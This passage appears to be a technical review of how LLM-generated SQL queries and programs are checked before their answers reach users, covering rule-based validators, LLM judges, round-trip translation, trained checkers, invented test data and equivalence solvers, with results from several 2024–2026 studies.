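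The accompanying benchmark has 400 tasks over two invented company databases, one for an online shop and one for a subscription software business. Besides standard questions, it includes ambiguous ones, unanswerable ones, questions affected by a renamed or retired column, and requests for forbidden actions such as changing data. In about half the tasks, no query is correct, and the right response is to ask for clarification, decline or refuse. Lee used 240 tasks for development, 80 for validation (choosing settings and comparing designs) and 80 for a single final test, keeping variants of the same question in the same group.

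Every query has to pass two sets of checks. The first is static and rejects writes, unknown or retired columns, and joins that the semantic layer forbids. The query then runs on a read-only connection without network access, under a time limit and a row cap. The second set checks that the query applied the required filters and period, and that the result is not empty and contains no impossible values. Query B would fail on the period. Query A would pass as long as the semantic layer permits joining orders to their lines, as any sensible one would, because neither set of checks counts repeated rows.

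Lee ran the checks on 140 queries known to be correct, and they rejected none. This is encouraging, but Lee had already corrected the rules against queries of this kind. An earlier version of the join rule did not allow tables with no direct link to appear in the same query, so it rejected correct queries from two families of questions. Lee fixed the rule and added a test that fails if the validator rejects a reference query. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how the rules would handle correct queries unlike those used to develop them.

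Of the answers that passed every gate, 14 of 86 were wrong in development (16%) and 8 of 24 in validation (33%), though 24 answers are too few for a precise rate. These percentages measure the user's risk of getting a wrong answer after every check has approved it. They are not false acceptance rates, which would also require the number of wrong queries that the gates stopped.

For the final test, Lee compared QueryProof with a 32-billion-parameter model that worked from a direct prompt, without the semantic layer or the checks. The main measure was the share of all tasks handled correctly, including those where the system should ask, decline or refuse. QueryProof handled 43 of the 80 tasks correctly and the larger model 24. Lee also reports false success, the share of returned answers that were wrong, which was 75% for the larger model (49 of 65) and 35% for QueryProof (13 of 37). The larger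 model's wrong answers include 16 queries that failed to run, which no user would have mistaken for an answer. Excluding those failures, 33 of its 49 remaining answers were wrong, or 67%, so the improvement is still large.

All 13 of QueryProof's false successes were answers to questions that it should have declined or asked the user to clarify. Of the 40 questions that the database could answer, it answered 24, all correctly, and declined or asked for clarification on the other 16, so its coverage was only 60%. This version had a step that withheld low-confidence answers or passed the question to a larger model. Without that step, QueryProof answered 28 of the 40 questions and got two wrong.

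Each system got 16 of the 32 standard questions right, so the improvement came from the other questions. QueryProof correctly handled all eight questions about renamed or retired columns, while the larger model handled none correctly. QueryProof also did better on ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Checking columns against a current catalog is about the easiest rule to write, and it would immediately benefit a company whose schema changes often.

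It is hard to say how far these results would carry over to another company, because one person designed the databases, questions, rules, labels and scoring, and all the data are synthetic. Before the final run, Lee found that five phrases in QueryProof's synonym list occurred only in test questions, and that together they matched all 16 of the ambiguous ones. Lee removed the phrases and disclosed the problem, but knowledge of the test questions may have influenced other design decisions. The larger model had neither the gates nor the semantic layer, and no experiment removed them separately, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

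QueryProof's lead of 24 percentage points in tasks handled correctly is also less certain than it first appears. The tasks come from only ten families of similar questions. Resampling whole families gives a 95% interval from −13 to 56 points, which includes zero, whereas treating the tasks as independent gives one from 11 to 38. Ten families are too few for the resampled interval to be reliable. I think the result is good evidence that the checks are worth trying, but not of how much they would help elsewhere.

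### Checks for nested company data

Company tables are not always flat like the shop's. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for data from DevRev, whose software tracks support tickets and other work items. A single column in these data can hold a list of records, such as all the tags on a ticket. To search the list, a query usually has to flatten it into separate rows, so a ticket with three tags becomes three rows. Adding up any value that belongs to the ticket then counts it three times, which is the same error as in Query A but with only one table.

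Their system checks for this fault with a model instead of a rule. Before execution, GPT-4.1 mini reviews whether the joins use suitable keys, the grain matches the question, and the query removes duplicates in the right place. If it finds a problem, the system returns the query to the generator, GPT-5.2, with an explanation.

The query then passes through ten fixed stages, the last of which runs it. Some stages silently repair small faults, such as a function name from another version of SQL. Others reject the query, for example if it contains several statements, leaves a placeholder unfilled or selects every column with `SELECT *`. One stage rejects any query that uses `LIKE`, SQL's operator for fuzzy text searches, because it can match too much. In the first section, a search of that kind counted Douglas Adams among the authors named Adam. The ban would have stopped that query, but it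 would also block a correct query for tickets with "refund" somewhere in the title. Varadharajan and colleagues do not report how many correct queries their checks block.

After execution, GPT-4.1 mini receives the question, the SQL and a preview of the result (the column names and first few rows). Its instructions are to be lenient and reject only clear contradictions. If someone asks how many tickets there are and the query returns a list of hundreds of tickets, it should reject the result. For Query A, the preview would contain only the figure 280, which contradicts nothing. Query B is more likely to be caught, because the SQL given to the model has no date condition.

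The system scored 91.7% on 900 questions about the DevRev data, against 37.1% for the best of three rival systems. That gap is hard to interpret because there were no reference answers. To count as correct, a query had to pass the system's own fixed checks, run successfully, and then be accepted by GPT-5.2, the same model that wrote the queries. GPT-5.2 judged each query from the question, the SQL and the first rows of the result, much as the internal reviewer does. If the generator, reviewer and judge all miss a repeated row, the inflated total counts as correct. A rival's query could also be marked wrong for using `LIKE`, even if its result was right.

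Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark of large company-style databases, is a more independent test. Reference answers are public for 120 of its 547 questions, and the system got 103 of those right (85.8%) according to the benchmark's own scoring script. The three rivals scored between 63% and 73% on the full set, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Several other systems scored above 90% on the full set. The tables in this benchmark are also flat, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the system avoids double counting in nested data.

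When Varadharajan and colleagues removed the fixed checks, accuracy on the DevRev questions fell by 5.9 points and the average number of database runs per question rose from 1.2 to 2.8. The extra runs are a real drawback, but part of the drop in accuracy may be automatic because the scoring requires a query to pass those checks. The researchers did not test the system without the model that reviews joins and grain, so there is no estimate of how many errors like Query A's that model catches.

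## Comparing the meaning of the query with the request

A language model can compare the request with the query and detect a mismatch even when no fixed rule covers it. There are two ways to do this. In direct judgement, the model receives the request, the schema and the query, and judges whether the query matches the request. In reverse translation, one model turns the query into a question without seeing the request, and a second step scores how well that question matches the request.

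### Asking for a verdict

The prompt for a direct judgement can be very short. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, tells the model that it is "a strict SQL reviewer" and asks it to answer YES or NO to whether the query has the right tables, columns, conditions and aggregation. The score is the probability that the model gave to YES, which is more fine-grained than the answer itself. Anthropic does not expose these probabilities, so Claude has to state a number from 0 to 100 instead.

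The judge should start from a clean prompt. Alrashed and colleagues use a fresh instance of the model that can't see the generator's reasoning, because a model that rereads its own reasoning tends to overlook the flaws in it. A model's stated confidence in a query it has just written is also unreliable. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review its queries, revise them if necessary and state its confidence. It reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the queries, but only 47% were correct.

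Query B, which returned €250, should be easy for a judge, because it has no date condition.

Query A, which returned €280, is harder. It has the right region, the right month and a sum of order totals, so a judge that checks for each part of the request will find them all. But the query also joins `order_lines` and uses nothing from it. A strong model can work out from the schema that the join repeats some totals, especially if it is prompted to look for this, as Varadharajan and colleagues' join reviewer is.

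### Translating the query back

Reverse translation grew out of a method for comparing AI models. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) describes a way to measure how well models write code without paying people to invent new problems. A model describes a passage from an existing program in at most 128 characters. The passage is then deleted, and the model writes it again from the description and the surrounding code. The round trip succeeds if the new version passes the program's existing tests. A model's score is its average over many round trips.

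On HumanEval, a standard set of small Python problems, these scores correlated at 0.96 with the usual accuracy scores across seven models. This is good evidence that round trips work for ranking models, but much weaker evidence that they work for checking whether a single answer is right, which is what an assistant needs.

When an assistant checks a query, the round trip also runs in the opposite direction from the one Allamanis and colleagues use. They translate code into words and back into code, so they can compare the two versions by running tests. The assistant translates a request into a query and then the query back into a question. No test can establish whether that question means the same as the request, so another model has to judge. Allamanis and colleagues warn that a round trip is only as informative as the comparison at the end of it.

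In Alrashed and colleagues' version, the translating model receives the query and the schema but not the request. If it also received the request, it could drift towards the user's wording and describe what the query was supposed to do. A separate call then rates how well the model's question matches the user's from 1 to 5, and the checker accepts the query at 4 or above. The researchers also tried yes-or-no verdicts and a continuous scale, but the five-point scale gave the best balance overall. Adding worked examples to the prompts made the check more lenient.

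The translation of Query B lacks the month that the manager asked about, so its score should be low.

The model might translate Query A back into "What was the total value of orders from European customers in March 2026?" That is a fair paraphrase of the request and would probably score 4 or 5. The double counting comes from the number of rows the join produces, which a natural-sounding question wouldn't mention. A literal translation would expose it: "For every line of every European order in March, what is the sum of the whole order's total?" But people don't ask questions like that, so a model that has to write a plausible question will tend to leave out the double counting.

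Allamanis and colleagues saw the same weakness in their own examples, where the description often left out an important part of the logic, in one case the condition under which the code runs. Their limit of 128 characters must have made this worse. Longer translations would help with Query A, but they also include details that the user never mentioned, and each of these could lead the comparing model to flag a correct query as wrong.

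*GBV-SQL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a model explain the finished query in detail, with particular attention to how it executes. The model compares this explanation with the request and rewrites the query if the two disagree. The system then compares the old and new versions, along with their results, and picks one.

In one of their examples, a BIRD question asks for the charter number of the school whose average writing score is 499. The database already stores each school's average in a column, but the generated query grouped the rows by charter number and averaged that column again. The detail matters because a short translation of the faulty query could easily read just like the original question, while an explanation of its steps would have to mention the second average.

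The translation step improved accuracy only slightly. With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, the full system answered 63.2% of BIRD's 1,534 development questions correctly, compared with 61.8% without the step, a difference of about 22 questions. Removing the last module, which tidies the output and repairs queries that crash or return nothing, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The 22-question gain comes from checking and rewriting together, so it does not show how many wrong queries the comparison detected. Chen and colleagues do not specify that the explaining model works without seeing the request, so their check is less strict than the one Alrashed and colleagues use.

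*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the free-form question with four lists, covering outputs, aggregations, filters and grouping. The system fills in the lists once from the request and once from the SQL, then compares them. For Query B, the request's filters include a month but the SQL's do not, so the checker can identify the missing filter as well as reject the query. For Query A, the two sets of lists are identical, with a sum of order totals, filters for Europe and March, and no grouping.

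### How well each signal predicts correctness

Richardson compared direct judgement with the cheaper signals an assistant could use instead. The test set was 800 questions from eight BIRD databases. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and Richardson scored the one it produced most often, which was correct 45% of the time. The signals had these AUROC scores (0.5 is chance):

| Signal | AUROC |
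|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| The tables and columns used resemble the wording of the question | 0.553 |
| Agreement among the eight attempts, by result | 0.613 |
| Agreement among the eight attempts, by structure of the query | 0.619 |
| The generator's own probability for the query | 0.669 |
| Agreement among the eight attempts, by exact text | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 |
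| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.822 |

The first row is the test mentioned in the previous section. Agreement and the generator's own probability do better, but they measure how strongly the model favors an answer, which can be high even when that answer is wrong.

This happened most with simple questions. On queries without arithmetic, subqueries, conditional logic or grouping, GPT-4o as judge scored 0.755, while agreement by exact text scored only 0.638 because the generator often made the same mistake every time. On the more complicated queries, GPT-4o's lead was smaller, 0.763 against 0.690.

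Most of the generator's errors were in the calculation, and the number of joins made little difference. Its accuracy was only 28% on questions that needed arithmetic, such as ratios and percentages. GPT-4o judged the queries for those questions well, scoring 0.813. It did worst on queries that group rows, scoring 0.609 compared with 0.651 for agreement among the attempts, although there were only 69 such queries.

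Richardson also varied what the judge could see. AUROC was 0.692 when the judge saw only the question and the query. Adding the schema barely changed it (0.688), and adding BIRD's notes on the meaning of terms and codes raised it to 0.724. A company that keeps a semantic layer should therefore give the relevant definitions to the judge as well as to the generator. The schema result is less encouraging for Query A, because a judge needs the schema to know that an order can have several lines.

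The same ordering held on Spider, where GPT-4o scored 0.712 and agreement 0.618 on 490 questions that involve several tables. But the generators in these experiments are old. A current model makes far fewer mistakes than GPT-4o-mini, and the ones that remain are presumably harder to spot. In Richardson's only test of this, switching to the somewhat stronger GPT-4.1-mini as generator lowered GPT-4o-mini's score as judge from 0.724 to 0.677, not far above agreement at 0.641. Richardson concludes that the judge should be at least as strong as the generator. A company that already uses the best available model to write its queries can't find a stronger judge, so it has to look for a different one.

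### Why a judge from another provider helps

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Models from the same developer share much of their training data and methods, so they are likely to miss some of the same errors. In Richardson's test, the scores from GPT-4o and Claude, which come from different developers, had a correlation of only 0.43. Combining the scores raised AUROC from 0.770 for GPT-4o alone to 0.822, a gain of 0.052 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.073).

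The combined score was also well calibrated, so it could serve as a probability. Of the queries that scored about 70%, roughly 70% were correct. Its calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct queries, was 0.03, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o alone and 0.21 for Claude alone.

That comparison gives the pair of judges an unfair advantage. Richardson combined the judges' scores using logistic regression, a formula whose weights came from queries already known to be right or wrong, and tested it on other queries. Richardson did not adjust the single judges' scores this way, and doing so for one of them would probably have improved its calibration too. A company that wants calibrated scores needs its own set of labeled queries.

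It is also unclear how much of the gain in AUROC comes from using two providers, because Richardson does not report a pair of judges from the same provider for comparison. GPT-4o and Claude were also scored differently, one by the probability it gave the word YES and the other by a number it stated, and this alone could make them disagree more often. I still expect a second provider to help, because the gain is well outside the margin of error and has a plausible explanation.

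To test the scores in practice, Richardson chose a cut-off on half of the questions, aiming for at most 30% wrong answers, and applied it to the other half. With all the signals combined, the assistant answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. No cut-off based only on agreement among attempts met the target. An assistant that answers so few questions is not much use, but this one relied on a generator that was wrong more often than right.

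### Newer judges in a working system

Judges have improved a great deal since GPT-4o-mini. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) examined a judge in daily use with telecom customer data. The judge is the last stage of a system that produces pairs of questions and matching SQL queries, which the company uses to evaluate and train its models. It receives the question, schema, query and first ten rows of the result, and decides whether the query is faithful to the question.

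Two of the researchers labeled 234 pairs, most of which the existing judge had flagged, and another 200 chosen at random. This is how well four judges agreed with them, measured by Cohen's kappa:

| Judge | Contested pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (the existing judge) | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |

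On the random pairs, the two researchers agreed at 0.87 before discussing their differences, so the two best judges were about as reliable as a person on ordinary cases. The contested pairs are an especially harsh test for GPT-4o-mini because the problems it reported determined which pairs were included.

On those pairs, GPT-4o-mini rejected 77% of the correct queries, and about two-thirds of these false alarms had the same cause. One column holds income grades from A to E, plus "z" for customers who gave no information. When "E" or "z" appeared in the result, the judge rejected the query for failing to exclude invalid grades, although the grades were valid and the question included no such requirement. Hiding the result rows raised the judge's agreement from 0.04 to 0.37, but it then accepted 60% of the faulty queries. Showing a judge more information does not always help, at least if the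 judge is weak.

GPT-5.4 mini had the opposite fault, blocking only 5% of the correct queries in the contested set but letting through 15 of the 42 faulty ones. This is a serious weakness in an assistant whose main danger is giving a plausible but wrong number, and the agreement score of 0.63 alone would not show it.

Adding GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, to the better GPT-5.4 mini lowered agreement from 0.63 to 0.57 when the system rejected a query only if both marked it wrong. The two disagreed on 154 pairs, and GPT-5.4 mini was right about 142 of them. A majority vote of the three stronger judges reached 0.73, hardly better than Qwen alone. Liu and colleagues got a larger gain, to 0.79, only by having a person decide the 10% of cases on which the three disagreed. Together with Richardson's result, this suggests choosing a second judge that is about as good as the first and makes its mistakes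 on different queries.

All of these queries use a single table, so they cannot contain a join that repeats rows. The high scores on random pairs therefore don't indicate how often a judge would catch Query A.

### Training a checker

Calling a large model for every answer takes time and money. An alternative is to train a smaller checker on queries already known to be right or wrong. Richardson used 6,400 labeled queries to train four checkers: a simple classifier that uses numerical features, a fine-tuned text encoder called ModernBERT, and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

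On databases that also appeared in the training data, the four scored between 0.77 and 0.80, as good as GPT-4o or slightly better. Richardson then left out one database at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. The scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.67, against 0.71 for GPT-4o, which had no special training.

Part of that fall may come from a change in how the scores were calculated. Richardson calculated GPT-4o's score from the same verdicts in two ways, getting 0.77 by pooling all the questions and 0.71 by averaging the scores of the separate databases. The scores for new databases are averages across databases. If the scores for familiar databases came from pooled questions, which seems likely, the trained checkers' performance fell by less than the difference between the raw scores. They still did worse than GPT-4o on every database left out.

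Several attempts to close the gap did little. Adding 20 databases from Spider to the training data brought the score to 0.68, and using a larger model made no difference. Training on a stronger judge's written explanations lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.56. Richardson interprets these results to mean that the checkers learn surface patterns of particular databases rather than how to reason about queries. This interpretation fits less well with the result that a checker trained on BIRD scored 0.713 on Spider, about the same as GPT-4o.

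A company with one stable database and a stock of past questions might still do well with a trained checker. When the cut-off was set to aim for 20% wrong answers, Richardson's simplest classifier let the assistant answer 21% of questions, compared with 9% when GPT-4o was the judge. The classifier doesn't call a judge, but one of its features is how well several attempts agree, so the generator has to write the query more than once.

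In *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to make queries easier for a trained checker to assess. Their system converts the SQL into a plan, a tree of operations such as filtering, joining and adding up, and breaks each operation into its parts. They created extra examples of wrong queries by altering correct ones and keeping those whose results changed. The checker uses very small models, with 0.3 and 0.6 billion parameters. It scored between 0.62 and 0.69 on BIRD and Spider, which supplied its training data, and between 0.60 and 0.70 on two benchmarks that were new to it. It did not do clearly worse on the new databases, but its scores were low on all four benchmarks. Chat models of similar size that were simply asked for a verdict scored between 0.45 and 0.59, close to guessing.

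### TraceSQL

A trained checker usually returns a bare score, which is little help to someone who wants to know what is wrong with the query. Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSQL*, built one whose decisions people can trace back to reasons. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 examine the question, the schema and the query. They look for ambiguity, check whether the database's documentation supports the tables, joins and filters used, list what the question requires, and compare that list with what the query does.
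2. The system turns these findings into 57 features, such as whether the grouping matches the request. A parser adds ten plain facts about the SQL, for example whether it contains a join or removes duplicates.
3. A small classifier made of seven decision trees combines the 67 features into a probability that the query is correct, and accepts the query at 50% or above.

The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 queries, half of them correct, and tested it on 1,521 generated queries from 11 BIRD databases that were not in the training data. They compared TraceSQL with GradeSQL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to estimate whether a query is correct. TraceSQL had a higher AUROC (0.645 against 0.583) and a higher F1 score (66.5% against 61.9%). F1 combines the share of accepted queries that are correct with the share of correct queries that are accepted.

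F1 overstates how well both TraceSQL and GradeSQL-7B perform. The scores for the separate databases imply that 57% of the test queries were correct, so a checker that accepted everything would have an F1 of 73%. The scores also imply that TraceSQL let through about 41% of the wrong queries and blocked about 35% of the correct ones, while GradeSQL-7B let through about 46% and blocked about 40%. TraceSQL's AUROC is close to what Richardson's trained checkers reached on new databases, even though TraceSQL relies mostly on two large models. Shukla and colleagues did not test how well GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 would do if simply asked whether a query was correct.

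The features that influenced the classifier most included whether the query removes duplicates, limits the number of rows or adds anything up. These features describe the form of the SQL, and none of them shows whether the query fits the request. No ambiguity feature was among the ten most important, partly because the training data paired a correct and a wrong query for each question, so both had the same ambiguity scores.

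A traceable decision can still be wrong. One question was for the top three drivers in the 2017 Chinese Grand Prix and their points. The generated query selected the race, sorted by points and kept three rows, but its result did not match the reference. TraceSQL gave the query a 57% chance of being correct and accepted it. According to the stored findings, the models had judged the tables, joins and ranking correct and given the query the highest score for matching the request. Someone investigating the error could see which findings led the classifier to accept the query, but the user would already have the wrong answer.

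Shukla and colleagues also ran both checkers on BIRD's 1,534 reference queries, which should nearly all pass. TraceSQL accepted 60% of them and GradeSQL-7B accepted 63%. Some reference queries are wrong, so not every rejection is a mistake. Liu and colleagues judged that about a quarter of those in one BIRD database were probably wrong. But even if a quarter of all the reference queries were wrong and TraceSQL rejected all of them, it would still have blocked about a fifth of the correct ones. TraceSQL's acceptance rate ranged from 30% in a database about debit cards to 75% in one about bank accounts and loans.

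## Testing generated code on small invented data

The checks in the previous section need a model to read the query and understand what it does. A test avoids this by running the query on a small synthetic database. Alrashed and colleagues call the method synthetic execution. It has four steps:

1. A model receives the request and the schema, but not the generated query, and invents a few rows for each table.
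2. A model works out the answer to the request from those rows.
3. The database engine runs the generated query on the same rows.
4. The checker compares the two answers and rejects the query if they differ.

In the data-first order, the model invents a small database and then works out the right answer. In the answer-first order, it picks a plausible answer, such as €100, and then invents a minimal database for which that answer is right. In Alrashed and colleagues' tests, answer-first let through slightly fewer wrong queries than data-first but blocked slightly more correct ones. Both orders are based on the assumption that inventing a small table with an obvious answer is easier for a model than writing correct SQL.

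Real company data is awkward to test on. A production database is usually too large for a model's prompt. A small random sample would fit, but it may not contain the rows a query is looking for. If the sample has no European orders from March, for example, a correct query for those orders returns an empty result, and so do many wrong queries. Invented data can deliberately include matching rows, as well as difficult cases such as zeros, missing values, duplicates and empty tables.

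### What the invented data must contain

Suppose the model invents one European order, dated 10 March 2026, with a total of €100 and two order lines. The expected revenue is €100. Query A counts the order once for each line and returns €200, so the checker rejects it. If the order has only one line, Query A returns €100 and passes. The table shows this case and some others, along with the results for Query B, which has no date condition.

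| Invented data | Expected | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A €100 March order with one line | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| A €100 March order with two lines | €100 | €200 | €100 |
| A €100 March order with no lines | €100 | NULL | €100 |
| A €100 March order and a €70 April order, one line each | €100 | €100 | €170 |
| Two €50 March orders, one with two lines and one with none | €100 | €100 | €100 |

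Test coverage is the extent to which a set of tests exercises the behavior that could go wrong. (Coverage can also mean how many requests the assistant answers, which is a separate measure.) If every order in a test database has only one line, the tests don't cover repeated rows, however many orders the database contains.

The last row of the table is worse because query A counts one order twice and drops the other, and the two errors cancel out. Several small databases with one awkward feature each are therefore safer than a single database with all of them. Alrashed and colleagues ask the model for several tests per request but don't guarantee that the tests cover every edge case, because that would take too long while a user is waiting.

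The request gives the model little help in choosing which cases to test. The manager asked about revenue and never mentioned products, so a model that has not seen the query has no particular reason to include an order with two lines. A prompt could ask for at least one repeated match wherever the schema allows it. This would catch Query A even if the model had not seen it.

*SynSQL* (2026) uses the same idea to evaluate text-to-SQL systems. It generates databases from the question and schema, without a reference query, to test whether a generated query stays correct when the data change.

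### When the test is wrong

A mismatch can also come from a mistake in the test. Alrashed and colleagues examined 45 cases in which synthetic execution had rejected both the reference query and the generator's own query for the same question. They blamed the test in 24 of them.

Some of these mistakes were only differences in form. For example, one answer might give a customer's identifier and the other the customer's name. In seven cases, the expected answer included columns that nobody had asked for, so a strict comparison failed even though the requested data were right. Telling the model to return only the requested data should remove many of these differences.

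In a subtler mistake, the model invented data to test a query for the average height of superheroes and used −1 for missing heights. If the invented heights are 180, 200 and −1, a person would ignore the −1 and expect 190, but an ordinary SQL average includes it and returns about 126. The test therefore rejects a query that would be correct on a database that marks missing values with NULL, as SQL intends.

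The expected answer can also be plainly wrong. In *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances*, Kikot, Shulgin and Xu (2026) asked Qwen3-Coder-30B which female account holders own credit cards and have loans. The database had two clients, and only one of them qualified. The model named both in 23% of runs with the tables in markdown and 35% with them in JSON. It is a fairly small model, and the strongest current ones should do better on a handful of rows. Kikot and colleagues ask three times and take the majority answer, which helps against random slips but not against a mistake the model makes most of the time.

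These examples all lead to false rejections, but a wrong expected answer can also make a wrong query pass. If the model adds €100 for each order line, its expected answer will be €200, so Query A will pass and the correct query will fail.

### Programs that come with their own tests

The equivalent for an ordinary program is a unit test, which calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The two-line order becomes:

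```python
orders = [{"id": 1, "date": "2026-03-10",
           "region": "Europe", "total": 100}]
lines = [{"order_id": 1}, {"order_id": 1}]

assert march_revenue(orders, lines, "Europe") == 100
```

The last line stops the program with an error if the function returns anything other than 100. Programmers have long written such tests by hand, and a model can write them along with the code. CodeT, an early example from 2022, has a model write several programs and a set of tests for the same task, runs the programs on the tests, and ranks the programs by how well their results agree.

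An assistant could require each program to pass the tests the model wrote with it. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, measured how well this works on two separate groups of 32 tasks from HumanEvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. Two models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b, made four attempts at each task. Every attempt had to include a function and at least three tests, and the models saw the task description but not the benchmark's own tests.

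To pass the screen, a program and its tests had to be in the right form, and the program had to pass those tests in a sandbox. Usami and colleagues also ran the programs on the benchmark's test suite, which had more than 22,000 inputs for the first group of tasks and more than 26,000 for the second.

| Tasks and model (128 attempts each) | Passed the screen | Passed the screen but failed the suite | Failed the screen but passed the suite |
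|---|---|---|---|
| First group, Qwen | 80 | 4 (5.0%) | 43 |
| First group, gpt-oss | 100 | 7 (7.0%) | 20 |
| Second group, Qwen | 83 | 4 (4.8%) | 34 |
| Second group, gpt-oss | 107 | 9 (8.4%) | 14 |

The failure rates of 5% to 8% are low mostly because the generators usually wrote correct programs. About 91% of the testable programs were correct before screening, and the screen raised that share to only 94%. Across the four rows, the screen accepted 24 of 47 wrong programs, a false acceptance rate of 51%, and blocked 111 of 457 correct ones, or 24%. The wrong programs are few and cluster on a small number of tasks. For example, all four of Qwen's accepted failures in the first group were attempts at the same task.

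The screen also did little to improve the answers a user would receive. In the first group, using gpt-oss's first program that compiled gave 28 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. Using the first that passed the screen gave 24 correct and 3 wrong, with 5 tasks unanswered, so users would get one fewer wrong answer but four fewer correct ones.

Many correct programs failed because of the execution contract, the rules for how the code and its tests are loaded and run together. In the first group, 54 correct programs failed their own tests. In 23 of these, the tests imported the function from a separate file, but the prompt did not specify a name for that file, and the researchers ran everything as a single script. When they supplied the missing module, 22 of the 23 passed. Across the first group, this change cut the number of blocked correct Qwen programs from 43 to 23. A company can avoid most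 of this trouble by specifying the file names in the prompt.

Other tests contained wrong answers. One task was to add up the character codes of the capital letters in a string. For "woArBld" the answer is 131, from A and B, but a model wrote a test that expected 213 because the model had also counted a capital R that isn't there. Two scripts each required the same function to return two different results for the same input, which no correct program could do.

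### What the controller study adds

Programmable logic controllers are industrial computers that run machinery. They repeat a short cycle, called a scan, in which they read the inputs, run a program and update the outputs. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 301 controller tasks, each with a reference program. A generated program passes only if its outputs match the reference program's after every scan.

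Eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, attempted the tasks using four existing generation methods. Of the resulting controller programs, 84.0% compiled but only 72.1% passed. The gap hardly depended on how strong the model was. When GPT-5.5 wrote programs directly, 96.7% compiled and 84.4% passed, so about one program in eight compiled but then misbehaved, much like a database query that runs but returns a wrong number.

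Chen and colleagues then tried choosing between programs using tests the model wrote itself. The model writes the tests from the requirements, and in a separate session it writes five programs without seeing those tests. After a round of repairs to programs that don't compile, the method picks the program that does best on the tests. It passed 83.3% of tasks, compared with 74.6% for a single direct attempt, but most of the gain came from the extra attempts and the repairs. Choosing by the tests instead of taking the first usable program added 1.6 points, turning 49 failures into passes and 10 passes into failures, and used about 50% more tokens.

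The tests were too unreliable to use as a strict pass/fail check. In a smaller trial with 24 tasks, 138 sets of tests ran properly on the reference program, but the program fully passed only 75 of them. Requiring a perfect score would have rejected a correct program nearly half the time. Ranking is more forgiving, since a program can still rank first despite failing a faulty test.

Controllers also need a kind of testing that a single query doesn't, because a program that keeps information from one scan to the next can go wrong briefly and recover. One program written by GPT-4o was supposed to shift a row of bits by one place, but it copied them in the wrong order, so the new bit overwrote all the others. A reset two scans later hid the error. Of the 157 failures that Chen and colleagues examined, checking only the final outputs would have missed 98. Tests of a data program that updates a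 running total should likewise check the intermediate values as well as the last one.

### One misunderstanding in both the code and the test

Chen and colleagues kept the tests and the code in separate sessions so that neither could influence the other. They point out that this controls the information each session receives but does not make the two sessions' interpretations independent. The same model reads the same requirements in both sessions and may misread them the same way.

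Suppose the manager means March 2026, but the model interprets "March" as March 2025. It invents a database with a €100 order from March 2025 and sets €100 as the expected result. The query uses the same wrong year and returns €100, which confirms only that the query matches the model's interpretation.

Usami and colleagues found a case like this in a task involving odd integers. A Qwen program treated 1.0 and 3.0 as integers, and so did its test, so the program passed. The benchmark excludes such numbers, and the program failed the separate suite. Some people would also count 1.0 as an integer, but whichever reading is right, the test could not have revealed the disagreement.

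Having a different model write the tests should help, for the same reason a second judge from another provider does. Giving that model the relevant entries from the semantic layer should help more when the mistake is about a company definition. The best protection is an expected answer from a person who knows the business, which is practical for a metric people ask about every week but not for a one-off question.

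It is also better to hide the tests from the generator, because a program written to satisfy a few known examples may fail on other inputs. In Wang, Qian and colleagues' *AgentSWE* (2026), AI coding agents built other agents while getting feedback on two sample cases. The builds that scored at least 90 out of 100 on those cases averaged 9.9 on hidden ones. Building an agent is much harder than writing a query, so the drop for a query should be far smaller.

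### Finding data on which two queries differ

Whether invented data contain a two-line order depends largely on luck. An equivalence checker instead searches for a counterexample, meaning a database on which two queries return different results. Given Query A and the correct revenue query, it should find a database containing an order with two lines or with none.

In *Bound to be Complete*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how such a search works. The checker first limits each table to a fixed number of rows, say one, and leaves the values in them unknown. It then translates both queries into formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for values that make the queries' results differ. If there are none, the checker raises the row limit and tries again.

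Their own checker represents a query as a function *f*(*t*) that gives the number of times a row *t* appears in the result. Two queries differ if some *t* has *f*₁(*t*) ≠ *f*₂(*t*). In one of their examples, the first query lists the hotels with fewer than four stars and adds a list of those that cost less than 500, while the second returns only the first list:

*f*₁(*t*) = hotel(*t*) × [stars < 4] + hotel(*t*) × [price < 500]

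*f*₂(*t*) = hotel(*t*) × [stars < 4]

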